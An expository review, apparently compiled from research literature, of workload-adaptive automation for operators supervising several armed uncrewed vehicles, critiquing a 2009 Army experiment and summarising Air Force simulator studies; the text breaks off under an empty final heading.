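# Workload-adaptive automation for operators supervising multiple armed uncrewed vehicles

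## Why one operator of several vehicles gets overloaded, and what adaptive automation does about it

Adaptive automation changes its level during use, in response to the operator or the situation. Engineers first proposed it for aircraft cockpits in the 1970s. Since the 1990s, US military researchers have tested it for operators who each supervise several uncrewed aircraft or ground vehicles. In the workload-adaptive form, software takes over part of the operator's work, such as identifying targets or planning routes, when it detects an overload. Afterwards it hands the work back or keeps it. The experiments used simulators and small groups of participants, and most date from 2004 to 2013.

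### The job

An operator of several vehicles sets goals, monitors and steps in when needed, while the vehicles steer themselves. Researchers call this supervisory control. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the work on one aircraft as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable, the next follows a route and avoids threats, and the outermost manages the mission, sensors and weapons. When an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it, so a person who has to hand-fly one aircraft has little attention left for anything else. In 2007 the Predator and the Shadow, two US military drones, each needed a crew of two, and the Department of Defense wanted one operator to control several aircraft instead. In every multi-aircraft study the paper reviewed, software already handled the innermost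 loop.

An operator supervising several vehicles has many tasks. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes a simulator study in which one person supervised four armed aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences. The aircraft took off with routes and targets already assigned. The operator rerouted them when threat areas appeared or moved, requested a later strike time when an aircraft was running late, gave the commands to arm and fire within fixed time windows, and answered questions from a simulated superior over text chat. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an Army simulation in which the operator also examined sensor images. When a white square marked a possible target in the aircraft's view, the operator zoomed in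 and picked its type from a list. Meanwhile, a ground vehicle elsewhere stopped at obstacles and waited for instructions, and radio messages came in. A soldier in the field would do all this in addition to ordinary duties such as local security.

### Why the load comes in bursts

Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the current tasks demand. Researchers often measure it with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). None of the subtasks above is especially demanding alone, and overload comes mostly from their timing.

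The vehicles run independently, so two of them may need help in the same minute. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people solve complex problems one at a time, so the second vehicle waits and a queue forms. Outside events also cluster, as when an enemy radar switches on just as a road turns out to be blocked. Planned events cluster too, because several aircraft may have overlapping strike windows. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) report in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, that people also respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after changing tasks. In one study of simulated robot teams, the delay was several seconds.

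An operator who is idle for most of an hour can still have several vehicles needing attention at once, and an average does not show this. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning to handle objects, timed how often a single robot needed human help and estimated that ten would take up between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of one shared operator's time, depending on the task. That is far below the 70 percent at which, according to Cummings and Mitchell, earlier studies found performance dropping off. But the estimate comes from a single robot, and the researchers note that their averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

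In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) analysed field exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one commander directed a mixed swarm of 100 ground and air vehicles. According to Oregon State University, where Adams works, the commander picked a prepared "play" for the swarm and made small adjustments to it, rather than steering each vehicle. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, though "just for a few minutes at a time", as Adams put it in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. IEEE Spectrum reports that the commander was in overload 3 percent of the time during one especially hard urban exercise.

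The commanders still completed their missions, which should weaken the case for elaborate remedies. The harm from a short overload presumably depends on which vehicle is waiting for the operator. A drone can hover for two minutes with little harm, but an armed aircraft can miss its attack window or drift into range of a missile battery.

### How many vehicles can one person handle?

The usual estimate rests on two quantities. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with a vehicle that wants attention. Neglect time is how long the operator can then leave that vehicle alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich proposed combining them in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), and the result goes by the name of fan-out:

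capacity = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

While one vehicle runs unattended, the operator has time to serve as many others as there are interaction times in its neglect time; the "+ 1" counts the unattended vehicle. If a vehicle can run alone for ten minutes (600 seconds) and each intervention takes 81.5 seconds, the average that Cummings and Mitchell measured, then 600 ÷ 81.5 is about 7.4, and the capacity is about 8.4 vehicles.

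*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) recounts that early user studies with simulated robots found a plateau at about eight robots, though the experimenters suspected that this number depended heavily on the task. Across the simulator studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared, the most vehicles one person managed ranged from one to twelve, and the number rose as software took over more of the navigation. A command that moves a whole group at once reduces the interaction time per vehicle, which is how a commander can direct a hundred. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of civilian drone pilots, used a version of the formula in choosing fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

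It describes an ideal operator, though, who notices every call at once and never has two on hand. Cummings and Mitchell corrected it by adding waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

capacity = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes the time a vehicle queues while the operator deals with another one, and the time it waits because the operator has not realised that it needs anything. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the first kind of wait averaged 35.0 seconds and the second 263.7 seconds. They count the second kind as a loss of situation awareness, the ability to notice what is happening, understand it and foresee what comes next.

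Adding both waits to the example raises the denominator to 81.5 + 35.0 + 263.7 = 380.2 seconds, and capacity falls from 8.4 vehicles to about 2.6. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes every intervention involves one full wait of each kind. If the operator overlooks only one call in three, capacity is about 3.9. The ten minutes of neglect time is also assumed for the sake of the arithmetic.

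Using their own data from the busier missions, Cummings and Mitchell found that the correction cut predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on which of four decision aids the operator had. They had only twelve participants, three for each aid, and they warn against generalising. They present the corrected figure as an upper limit, not a forecast, and it covers only vehicles that are alike and work independently. The formula also partly counts the same time twice, because while one vehicle waits in the queue, the operator is doing useful work on another.

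Calls the operator had not noticed made up 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter missions and 72 percent in the busier ones. If that holds elsewhere, an operator's capacity depends less on how fast they work than on whether they notice what needs doing. Aids can make operators notice less. One of the four flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, and operators who had it became so absorbed in adjusting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

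### What a machine can take over, and how much of it

The level of automation is how much of one task the machine does, from nothing, through suggesting options, to acting alone. Researchers commonly use a ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978. In the version Chen and colleagues reproduce, the person does everything at step 1. At step 4, the machine suggests one course of action. At step 5, called management by consent, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At step 6, called management by exception, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From step 7 upwards, it acts without asking, and the steps differ in how much it tells the person afterwards.

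A single number is too coarse for a job with several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level:

1. Acquiring information, for example collecting images and sensor returns.
2. Analysing it, for example marking a shape that is probably a vehicle.
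3. Choosing an action, for example recommending which target to strike first.
4. Carrying the action out, for example releasing the weapon.

The level of automation can differ between stages within one system. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo rate the automation in THAAD, the US Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles, as relatively high in the first three stages and low in the fourth, where a person keeps control. Target cueing, the software that detects or identifies possible targets and shows them to the operator, belongs to the first two stages.

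Automation also differs in whether its share of the work changes during the mission, and who changes it. Static automation is on or off by design or by schedule, regardless of the operator's state. With adaptive automation, the system changes the level during the mission, and with adaptable automation, the operator does. For example, the same target cueing tool is static if it runs from take-off to landing, adaptive if it starts when the system finds the operator falling behind, and adaptable if the operator switches it on.

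### The problem adaptive automation was meant to solve

Adaptive automation is usually credited to the engineer William Rouse, who proposed it in 1976 and a year later outlined a scheme for moving tasks between person and computer according to the person's workload at the moment. Rouse recalled that pilots' comments in 1974 and 1975 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found them positive, though still conservative.

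*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report on fighter cockpits for the US Navy, is the fullest early statement of the problem. Without automation, a fighter pilot would be overwhelmed at certain moments of a flight. With permanent automation, the pilot becomes a monitor who relies on the machine too readily, loses manual skill and loses track of what the aircraft is doing. Some airline pilots were flying by hand to stay in practice. Permanent automation doesn't necessarily free the pilot's attention either, because any critical function that is not perfectly reliable has to be watched. A pilot who is watching can step in within about a second, but one who is busy elsewhere needs several seconds, which may be too long.

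There was little experimental support for these worries in 1992, as the report acknowledges. One experiment found that people who only watched a control task spotted failures more slowly than people who were also steering. Another, with a sorting task, found the reverse, and a third found no effect on what people remembered from their displays.

Adaptive automation offered a compromise between the two. The machine would do the task when workload peaked, and the operator would do it the rest of the time, which would keep them in practice and aware of the situation. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to keep workload near some optimum rather than as low as possible, since a bored operator also misses things.

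### The loop and its triggers

Adaptive automation estimates the operator's workload from a measure such as the share of recent map changes the operator noticed. If the measure crosses a threshold that indicates overload, the system takes over all or part of a task. It keeps measuring and returns the work once the operator has recovered, although some designs leave the automation on.

Each step can go wrong. A measure may show that someone is overloaded without showing which kind of work is responsible. A pilot swamped by displays may have no difficulty listening, so taking over the radio would relieve the wrong kind of load. A threshold suited to the average pilot gives needless help to a good one, which is why Parasuraman and colleagues wanted thresholds for individuals, perhaps adjusted for recent workload. When automation is withdrawn after a long spell, the operator may need time to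 pick the task up again, and if it switches on and off rapidly, the operator may never settle into the task.

Delay is also a problem. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo caution that performance measures take from tens of seconds to many minutes to show a change. If overloads last only a few minutes, as in the DARPA exercises, help could arrive after the workload has peaked.

Much therefore hangs on the trigger, the signal and the rule that start or stop a handover. The standard list has five kinds:

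- Critical events: help starts when something that planners specified beforehand happens, for instance when a missile battery comes within a set range.
- Operator performance: the system scores the operator's work during the mission and steps in when the score crosses a limit.
- Physiology: sensors record signals such as brain activity, heart rate and pupil size, from which software infers the operator's state.
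- Models of the operator: a model predicts when a person will have too much to do, or what that person is trying to do, and the system acts on the prediction.
- Combinations: the system uses two or more of these together, so that one can cover the weaknesses of another.

Parasuraman and colleagues gave four main methods in the 1992 report and mentioned combinations only in passing. Later writers credit the whole list to that report, but the count of five appears in the 2007 paper by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo. Parasuraman and colleagues also acknowledged in 1992 that their design advice rested largely on "armchair" analysis, because hardly anyone had tested whether adaptive automation worked.

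### An early objection

In 1994 Billings and Woods, two specialists in aviation safety, objected that a system which changes its own behaviour is harder to predict. The operator has to keep track of both the vehicles and which tasks the machine is currently doing. This creates a risk of mode confusion, which means acting on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. Pilots were already prone to it with ordinary cockpit automation. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which pilots noticed only 1 of 32 unexpected mode changes. Software that changes modes by itself when the operator is busiest could plausibly add to the overload it is meant to reduce.

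Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo took the objection seriously. They thought simulator studies suggested otherwise, but were unsure whether the results would hold in practice. Letting the operator decide when to automate would make the system more predictable, but it would add a task when the operator has the least attention to spare. As a compromise for early systems, they recommended that the software either ask permission before taking over or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects. In emergencies that threaten the crew, they would let the system act without asking.

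## The Army experiment that handed over target identification when operators missed changes on the map

In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009), Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser reported a test of adaptive automation. With funding from the Army Research Laboratory, they simulated a scouting mission with one aircraft and one ground vehicle. Automated target recognition software took over identifying targets if the operator was missing too many changes on the map. Participants noticed 57.8 percent of the changes after the handover, compared with 42.9 percent when the software came on by schedule and 22.6 percent with no software. The researchers concluded that adaptive automation worked better than static automation.

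That conclusion is hard to accept because they also found that the trigger switched the software on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same point in the mission as the schedule did.

### The simulated mission

The Army simulation in which operators examined sensor images while a ground vehicle waited at obstacles was called the Robotic NCO, after the Army's non-commissioned officers. Participants played a robotics operator scouting ahead of a platoon. Both vehicles followed planned routes, and the operator had four tasks, each in its own window on one computer screen:

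- Aircraft targets. The operator had six seconds to mark each possible target as "enemy" or "unknown". After that it vanished and counted as missed.
- Ground vehicle. The vehicle stopped seven times per mission, three times at places worth inspecting and four times at obstacles, two of which it could drive over. Each time its status bar flashed, and the operator told it to continue or to take another route.
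- Radio. Twenty call signs came over the speaker and appeared as text. The operator had five seconds to acknowledge their own and had to ignore the others. Four yes-or-no questions tested situation awareness, for example whether there were enemy troops within two grid squares of a certain sector.
- Map. Eight times per mission, an icon already on the map jumped two grid squares. An operator who noticed pressed the space bar, without having to say what had moved.

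The busier version, with 20 aircraft targets, had 59 events in five minutes, or about one every five seconds, though many of the radio calls needed no answer. That is a heavy load for two vehicles, and much of it came from the radio and the map.

To keep participants from ignoring a task once software had taken it over, the researchers told them they would have to choose the best path for the platoon at the end of each mission. These choices were the closest thing in the experiment to a mission result, but the researchers did not report how good they were.

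### What people missed without any help

The researchers first measured how much people miss without automation. Sixteen young adults each ran eight missions. The aircraft found either 10 or 20 targets, and the participant's own call sign made up either 16 or 4 of the 20 radio calls. The condition with 4 calls is harder, because a person who hears their own call sign most of the time can acknowledge almost every call.

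Participants noticed 35.2 percent of the map changes that happened while they were working on aircraft targets, but only 13.3 percent of those that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing. People often miss a visible change if something else on the screen flashes or moves at the same moment, which psychologists call change blindness. Durlach and Chen had already studied the problem in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays* (2003), using one of the Army's digital battlefield maps with no more than two icons on it at a time.

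Without flashes, participants also noticed fewer changes when there were more targets, 42.2 percent with 10 and 28.1 percent with 20. During flashes, they noticed about 13 percent with either number, probably because the rate was already too low to fall much further.

Parasuraman and colleagues took these results as a sign that change detection was sensitive enough to trigger automation. But a low score can come from overload or from a status bar that flashed at the wrong moment, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which. Scores were also low in every condition, with averages ranging from 9.4 to 43.8 percent, so even in the best condition people missed more than half of the changes on average.

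Difficulty had mixed effects on the other tasks. Participants took longer to acknowledge their own call sign when it was rare (3.42 seconds against 2.33). In missions with 20 targets, they also took longer to deal with the stopped ground vehicle (5.85 seconds against 3.84). But they identified targets slightly faster in those missions, which the researchers could not explain. On average, they answered 2.67 of the four awareness questions correctly, and neither kind of difficulty significantly affected this score.

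For the main experiment, the researchers fixed the number of targets at 20 and varied only the radio task. From here on, "high load" means a rare call sign, with the same vehicles and number of targets as in the "low load" missions.

### The rule for the handover

A second group of 16 young adults, aged 18 to 28, each ran twelve five-minute missions. They did each of three conditions twice at low load and twice at high load:

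- Manual: the operator did all four tasks throughout.
- Static: the ATR came on halfway through the mission, whatever the operator's score.
- Adaptive: the ATR came on halfway through the mission only if the operator's score was too low.

In the adaptive condition, the software counted the map changes the operator noticed. If the operator had noticed fewer than half by the fourth change, at about 2.5 minutes, the software announced in speech and text that the ATR was available, and the ATR identified targets for the rest of the mission. Otherwise, the operator kept identifying targets manually. The software checked only once per mission, so the experiment did not test the second half of the adaptive loop, handing the task back to the operator.

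With the ATR on, the operator still had to check its results, keep track of where the aircraft was, and answer questions about the enemy units it had found.

The idea of using an individual's performance to trigger a change in automation came from an earlier flight simulation. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display while they steered and managed fuel, in three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task themselves for ten minutes. In another group, people did so only if they had been monitoring poorly. Both arrangements improved monitoring.

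In 1996 the handover went from machine to person, the opposite of the 2009 direction. The 1996 group that changed over on a schedule counted as adaptive and was called "model-based". The 2009 researchers called scheduled changeover both "static" and "model-based". So "adaptive beat static" in the 2009 paper means that a trigger based on the operator's own score beat a schedule. Automation was not on for the whole mission in the static condition.

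### How noisy is a score out of four?

With four map changes, an operator can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Luck therefore matters a good deal. Suppose an operator notices each change with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of noticing none or only one out of four is

(1 − p)⁴ + 4p(1 − p)³

If noticing two out of four changes counts as a pass, the ATR has about a 31 percent chance (1/16 + 4/16) of coming on for an operator who notices half of all changes in the long run.

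It isn't clear from the wording whether two out of four did count as a pass. The researchers wrote that the ATR came on for an operator who did not meet the threshold, and that it stayed off for one who exceeded it. An operator with exactly 50 percent meets the threshold without exceeding it. The choice makes a large difference:

| Share of changes the operator truly notices | Chance of getting the ATR if two of four is a pass | Chance of getting the ATR if a pass takes three of four |
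|---|---|---|
| 25% | 74% | 95% |
| 50% | 31% | 69% |
| 75% | 5% | 26% |

About a quarter of operators who notice only one change in four get no help under the lenient rule, and about a quarter of those who notice three in four get help they don't need under the strict rule.

The number of handovers suggests that the researchers used the strict rule. They gave no average for the first half of the missions, but their other averages imply that participants noticed about 22 percent of the changes in that half. At that rate, the lenient rule would have left the ATR off in about 14 of the 64 adaptive missions, and the strict rule in about 2. The ATR actually stayed off in 4. This estimate assumes that all participants were equally good at noticing changes, which they surely weren't, but 4 is far below 14.

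A score based on the first four changes may be even noisier than the table suggests. Half of the eight changes in a mission came while the status bar was flashing, and the researchers did not report how many of those were among the first four. An operator who had three of them in the first four would score worse than an equally able operator who had one.

Counting more changes would make the trigger more accurate. With twenty changes and a pass mark of ten, an operator who truly notices 25 percent would miss out on help about 1 percent of the time, and one who notices 75 percent would get it by mistake less than half a percent of the time. But at the experiment's pace, twenty changes would take 12.5 minutes, longer than two missions. Any trigger that scores occasional events has this trade-off between accuracy and speed.

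Showing more changes per minute would speed up the count but also give the operator more to do. In the 2007 paper *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, two of the researchers and their colleague Michael Barnes had warned against giving soldiers another secondary task, and suggested scoring them on tasks they already had. Outside the laboratory, this trigger would also need software that could detect which changes mattered and whether the operator had seen them. The experimenters knew both because they had moved the icons themselves and asked operators to press a key when they saw a change.

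The trigger failed to separate people mainly because its threshold was too high, not because of noise. Every average in the first experiment, including the best one of 43.8 percent, fell below the 50 percent threshold. The researchers had expected "many participants" to receive help, and more of them at high load, but the ATR came on in 28 of the 32 adaptive missions at low load and in all 32 at high load.

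### What changed after the handover

The three conditions did not differ significantly in map changes noticed, radio performance or awareness answers during the first half of the missions, when everyone was working by hand. After the midpoint they did:

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
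| Time to acknowledge own call sign | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |
| Workload rating, 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The clearest finding is that even the scheduled ATR helped, nearly doubling the share of map changes that people noticed from 22.6 to 42.9 percent. This is plausible because identifying targets was a visual task with a six-second limit, in a different window from the map. The second half of each mission had only four changes, so people noticed an average of about 0.9 when they identified targets by hand, 1.7 with the scheduled ATR and 2.3 with the adaptive one.

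Participants also acknowledged more of their call signs with the ATR than without it, and more in the adaptive condition than in the static one. The time they took to deal with the stopped ground vehicle did not differ between conditions, so any attention the automation freed went to the map and the radio.

The experiment provides no comparison for target identification itself, because the ATR did that task in the second half. The researchers describe no mistakes by the ATR, so the experiment provides little evidence about wrong target cues.

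The awareness scores are somewhat suspect. The questions were yes-or-no, so random guessing should get about half of them right, but participants in the manual condition got only 29.7 percent. In the first experiment, people also working by hand answered about 67 percent correctly over the whole mission. The most likely explanation is that unanswered questions counted as wrong and that people in the second half of a manual mission often failed to answer, though the researchers don't say so. In that case, the scores partly measure whether someone had time to reply, and the large gain with automation may come as much from having spare time as from understanding the situation better.

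Adaptive automation did not do significantly better than static automation on these questions. The 2007 article, which previewed the same experiment, had reported that the awareness results matched those for change detection, where adaptive automation did do better. The full paper withdrew that claim and suggested that two questions per half-mission were too few to detect a difference, which may be right.

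The workload ratings have a different limitation. Participants gave one rating at the end of each mission, so it also covers the first half, when the three conditions were identical. The ratings showed no effect of radio load either, even though participants noticed fewer map changes at high load (27.2 percent against 36.0) and acknowledged fewer of their own call signs (65.3 percent against 86.9). Either participants did not feel the extra load, or a single rating was not sensitive enough to detect it.

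### Did adaptive automation really beat static automation?

Operators detected 14.9 percentage points more of the map changes in the adaptive condition than in the static one. If the two conditions were equivalent, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than 2 experiments out of 100, and a gap as large as the one in workload ratings would be even rarer. The remaining question is whether the adaptive trigger caused these differences.

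The researchers attributed the results to the trigger. They argued that monitoring the individual gets help to the people who need it when they need it, which a schedule cannot do. This can explain the results only if the trigger provided help differently from the schedule. At high load, however, the ATR came on at the midpoint of every mission in both conditions, with the same software and, as far as the description goes, the same announcement.

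At low load the trigger left the ATR off in four missions, but those missions can't explain the gap either. Even if the participants had noticed every change in them and would have noticed none with the scheduled ATR, this would have raised the adaptive average by only 4/64, or 6.3 percentage points, which is less than half of the gap. The real effect must be far smaller, because participants without the ATR did no better after the midpoint than those with it. The researchers also found that excluding these participants did not change the statistical results.

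The researchers had predicted that adaptive automation would have its largest advantage at high load, but they found no significant evidence of this. There was no reason to expect it, because the trigger made the two conditions the same at high load. If selective timing were what mattered, the advantage should have vanished there.

*Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming* (Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues, 2008), a summary of a five-year Army research programme, nevertheless reported that adaptive automation was better than both the manual and static conditions. Barnes and colleagues said this was because adaptive automation keeps the operator "in the loop", whereas full automation may lead to complacency and inattention. But the static condition in this experiment wasn't full automation. In both automated conditions, operators identified targets by hand for the first 2.5 minutes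 and then left the job to the ATR, so they were out of the loop for the same length of time. Barnes and colleagues also cited five experiments with generally consistent evidence for adaptive automation, but they gave no numbers for the other four.

Parasuraman and colleagues are also inconsistent about the size of the gain, giving it as 54 percent in the results and 34 percent in the discussion. Going from 42.9 to 57.8 is a relative gain of about 35 percent, so the second figure is nearly right and the first is probably a mistake. They also say that automation in general improved change detection by 112 percent, from 22.6 to 50.3 percent, but the increase between those numbers is 123 percent. These errors don't change the direction of any result, but quoting the 54 percent figure overstates the advantage by half.

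### What else could explain the gap

The trigger can't explain much, so something else must have differed between the two conditions. The possible differences below are inferences from the design, and the researchers tested none of them.

The missions may have differed between conditions. The researchers combined three conditions with two loads to make six mission scenarios, but they don't say whether each condition kept the same script of targets and icon movements for every participant. If so, the adaptive score would come from only eight icon movements, four at each load, which each participant saw twice. A few icons easier to spot could then produce a lead of several points. Rotating the scripts among the conditions would prevent this, and the researchers may have done that without mentioning it.

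Participants knew that an ATR might come on, but it's unclear whether they knew the rule that triggered it in adaptive missions. Someone who knew the rule could take the announcement as a sign that they had been missing changes, and start watching the map more closely. In a static mission, the announcement would not indicate this. The radio results fit this idea to some extent. The scheduled ATR cut the time to acknowledge a call sign by 0.03 seconds, which was not significant, while the same software in the adaptive condition cut it by 0.24 seconds. The software alone seems unlikely to have caused that difference, but a more alert operator could have. But if nobody explained the rule, participants would have found it almost impossible to work out from experience, because the ATR came on nearly every time.

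Practice is a weaker explanation for the results. The researchers varied the order of the missions between participants, but 16 people don't divide evenly among three conditions, so the order was probably not perfectly balanced. If people improved with practice, a condition that tended to come later would look better. But the researchers ran every condition twice and found that repetition did not interact with any of the effects.

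The gap could still be due to chance. It amounts to roughly two or three more icon movements noticed per participant, out of 16. The workload and radio results also favored the adaptive condition, but they aren't independent evidence, because the same 16 people produced all the measures in the same missions. Anyone who happened to be more alert in their adaptive missions would do better on several measures at once. Still, the workload difference was large and consistent enough that chance alone seems the least satisfying of these explanations. Unequal scripts or something in the instructions look more likely, though the published account doesn't settle the question.

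### The trigger was also the test

The experiment used change detection to decide who got help and also as the main measure of whether that help worked, which creates some problems.

Regression to the mean could produce an apparent gain. The trigger selects operators who have just done badly, some of them through bad luck, and those operators will tend to do better on the next four changes with or without help. For example, an operator who notices half of all changes on average will sometimes notice none or only one of the first four. The average score across those cases is 20 percent. The operator's expected score on the next four is still 50 percent, so the score would appear to rise by 30 points without any help.

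Regression to the mean doesn't explain why adaptive automation beat static automation, because the trigger selected almost everybody and the comparison used the same people in both conditions. Nor does it explain the gain over manual work, where scores did not rise similarly. It does undermine the researchers' claim that the ATR evened out differences between participants. At low load in the first round of adaptive missions, three participants passed the threshold and 13 did not. The two groups performed alike in the second half, which the researchers described as the ATR "bringing up" the 13 to the level of the other three. But part of the first-half difference was luck, so the groups would have moved closer together even without the ATR. With only three people in one group, the comparison could also have missed a real difference.

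A score based on key presses can also rise without the operator becoming more aware of the map, because someone who presses the space bar at every suspicion will catch more changes. The researchers counted how many changes people noticed but did not report how often they pressed the bar when nothing had moved. Such pressing could matter more if participants believed that their map score affected the help they received.

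Noticing that an icon has jumped is only the first part of situation awareness. An operator could press the key without knowing which unit had moved or what the move meant for the platoon. The radio questions tested more than noticing, and operators did not score significantly better on them in the adaptive condition than in the static one.

### What a fair test would need

A test of adaptive timing needs a trigger that gives help to some people but not others. With these scores, a threshold near 25 percent would have split the group more evenly, though the split would have been rather random because each score was out of four. A threshold based on each person's usual score would come closer to the original idea.

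It also needs a comparison in which people get the same amount of help at times unrelated to their need. In a yoked design, each participant receives help at the moments when the trigger gave it to someone else. If the trigger's timing matters, people whose own scores trigger the help should do better than their yoked partners. The 2009 experiment nearly included this comparison by accident, since the schedule and the trigger gave nearly identical help. On that reading, the two conditions should have tied.

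Five-minute missions with 2.5 minutes of automation also leave little time for complacency and loss of skill to develop, and these are the problems adaptive automation was supposed to prevent. People had 90 minutes in the 1996 flight simulation, where the benefit came from briefly giving a task back to them.

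## The Air Force experiments that raised and lowered automation by the operator's scores on several tasks

In the Army experiment, operators got automated help once, based on one score, and kept it. Between 2009 and 2013, the Air Force Research Laboratory, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, tested adaptive automation software that timed the operator on five kinds of task throughout a mission and raised or lowered the automation of one of them as the times changed. In two experiments, operators did better with this scheme than with automation that stayed at one level. A third experiment compared the scheme with automation that changed level on a schedule, whatever the operator was doing, and found no significant difference in performance.

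*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises the whole programme. It gives few sample sizes and no test statistics, so readers can tell the direction of most effects but not their size.

### The simulator

The experiments used ALOA (Adaptive Levels of Autonomy), a simulated station for controlling several aircraft, developed by the company OR Concepts Applied. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005), by the station's designers Johnson, Leen and colleagues, defines separate levels of automation for four tasks: allocating targets to aircraft, planning routes, analysing images and controlling weapons. Each task could run manually, fully automatically or somewhere in between, so an experimenter could automate routing heavily and leave the images to the operator. The experiments described here varied the automation of allocation,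 routing and image analysis, and none automated weapon control.

Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, a master's thesis for the Air Force Institute of Technology, describes the operator's job in most detail. In her version, a 15-minute mission contained:

- Thirty images. The operator counted the green diamonds among other shapes laid over each picture, and had 20 seconds to do it.
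- Five allocations. When the mission commander added targets, the operator assigned them to the nearest aircraft with the right sensor.
- Five reroutings. After each allocation, the operator had the software draw up new routes, approved one for each aircraft and checked the map for errors.
- Seventeen red airplanes. A red symbol appeared at a random place on the map, and the operator had ten seconds to click on it.
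- Seventeen warning lights. When a light turned from green to yellow, the operator clicked on it.

That makes 74 events, or about one every 12 seconds. The operator also answered the commander's questions over text chat, but the chat did not affect the trigger.

Image analysis had three levels of automation. At the low level, the operator chose from eight possible counts. At the medium level, the software highlighted the count it recommended. At the high level, the software showed only its recommendation, which the operator could accept or reject. If the operator didn't answer within 20 seconds, the software accepted the recommendation automatically. The recommendation was right for 24 of the 30 images.

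### What happened when the levels stayed fixed

Before changing automation levels during a mission, the laboratory studied fixed levels. A 2009 experiment compared three levels of routing automation, with one aircraft or three. Operators took longer over routing when automation was high, because they checked the work of an aid that sometimes made mistakes. Ruff and Calhoun concluded that a highly automated aid has to make its reasons visible so that the operator can check them quickly. The result is also a problem for any trigger that treats slowness as a sign of overload, because if more automation makes operators slower, their longer times will keep the automation high.

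In another 2009 experiment, operators allocated new targets and then rerouted the aircraft to reach them. Each task had either low or high automation. On average, operators finished both tasks faster when the two levels were the same than when they differed, so the benefit of automating one task depended on the level of the other. High automation on both tasks was not necessarily best, because the average for matching levels includes the combination in which both were low. Operators also did better on the images, probably because high automation of the planning tasks left them more time.

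The participants had rated their workload as fairly low, so in 2011 the laboratory repeated the experiment with more frequent and more difficult tasks. Similar levels of automation across tasks again gave better results than mixed levels, this time on several tasks. The researchers took this as evidence of mode confusion. They thought operators lost track of what the software would do for them when one task was heavily automated and the next hardly at all.

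That is plausible, but Ruff and Calhoun don't report how many times operators acted on a false belief. Mixed levels also force the operator to alternate between doing one task and checking the machine's work on another, which could slow down even someone who knew every setting. A clearer display of the current levels would cure confusion but do little to reduce delays from switching.

The 2011 experiment also varied the routing aid's reliability. With high automation, operators seem to have grown complacent and missed, for instance, a routing error that came after a run of correct routes. With low automation, the aid's reliability mattered less. A follow-up made both the allocation and routing aids unreliable and required operators to inspect the routes on the map. Again, the automation level of one task affected performance on others.

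A further study of only 12 participants found many links between personality and performance, but they differed between tasks. People who scored high on a scale called Emotion rerouted more accurately at either level of automation, but allocated more accurately only when allocation was highly automated. With so many measures and so few people, some of these links are probably due to chance.

### Why mixed levels are a problem for adaptive automation

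Adaptive automation tends to leave different tasks at different levels of automation. If allocation and routing both start with low automation and the system raises routing when the operator is overloaded, the operator ends up with one of the mixed settings that slowed people down in the fixed-level experiments. The operator also has to notice the change while already busy. Ruff and Calhoun warn that raising a level to relieve an overloaded operator, or lowering one to prevent complacency, could do more harm than good if it increases mode confusion. Billings and Woods made a similar objection in 1994, and the ALOA results gave it some experimental support.

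Raising the automation of both tasks together would keep their levels similar but change the operator's job more. It is also hard to tell when two levels match. Ruff and Calhoun ask whether a list of options for allocation is the same level as a list of options for routing. They also ask whether smaller differences between levels would cause problems, since their experiments had compared a low level with a high one.

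In the adaptive experiments, the laboratory changed only the automation level of image analysis. This left operators with three configurations to keep track of and avoided the pair of tasks for which mixed levels had caused problems. The experiments therefore did not test the case that the earlier results gave most reason to worry about.

### How the trigger turned task times into a level

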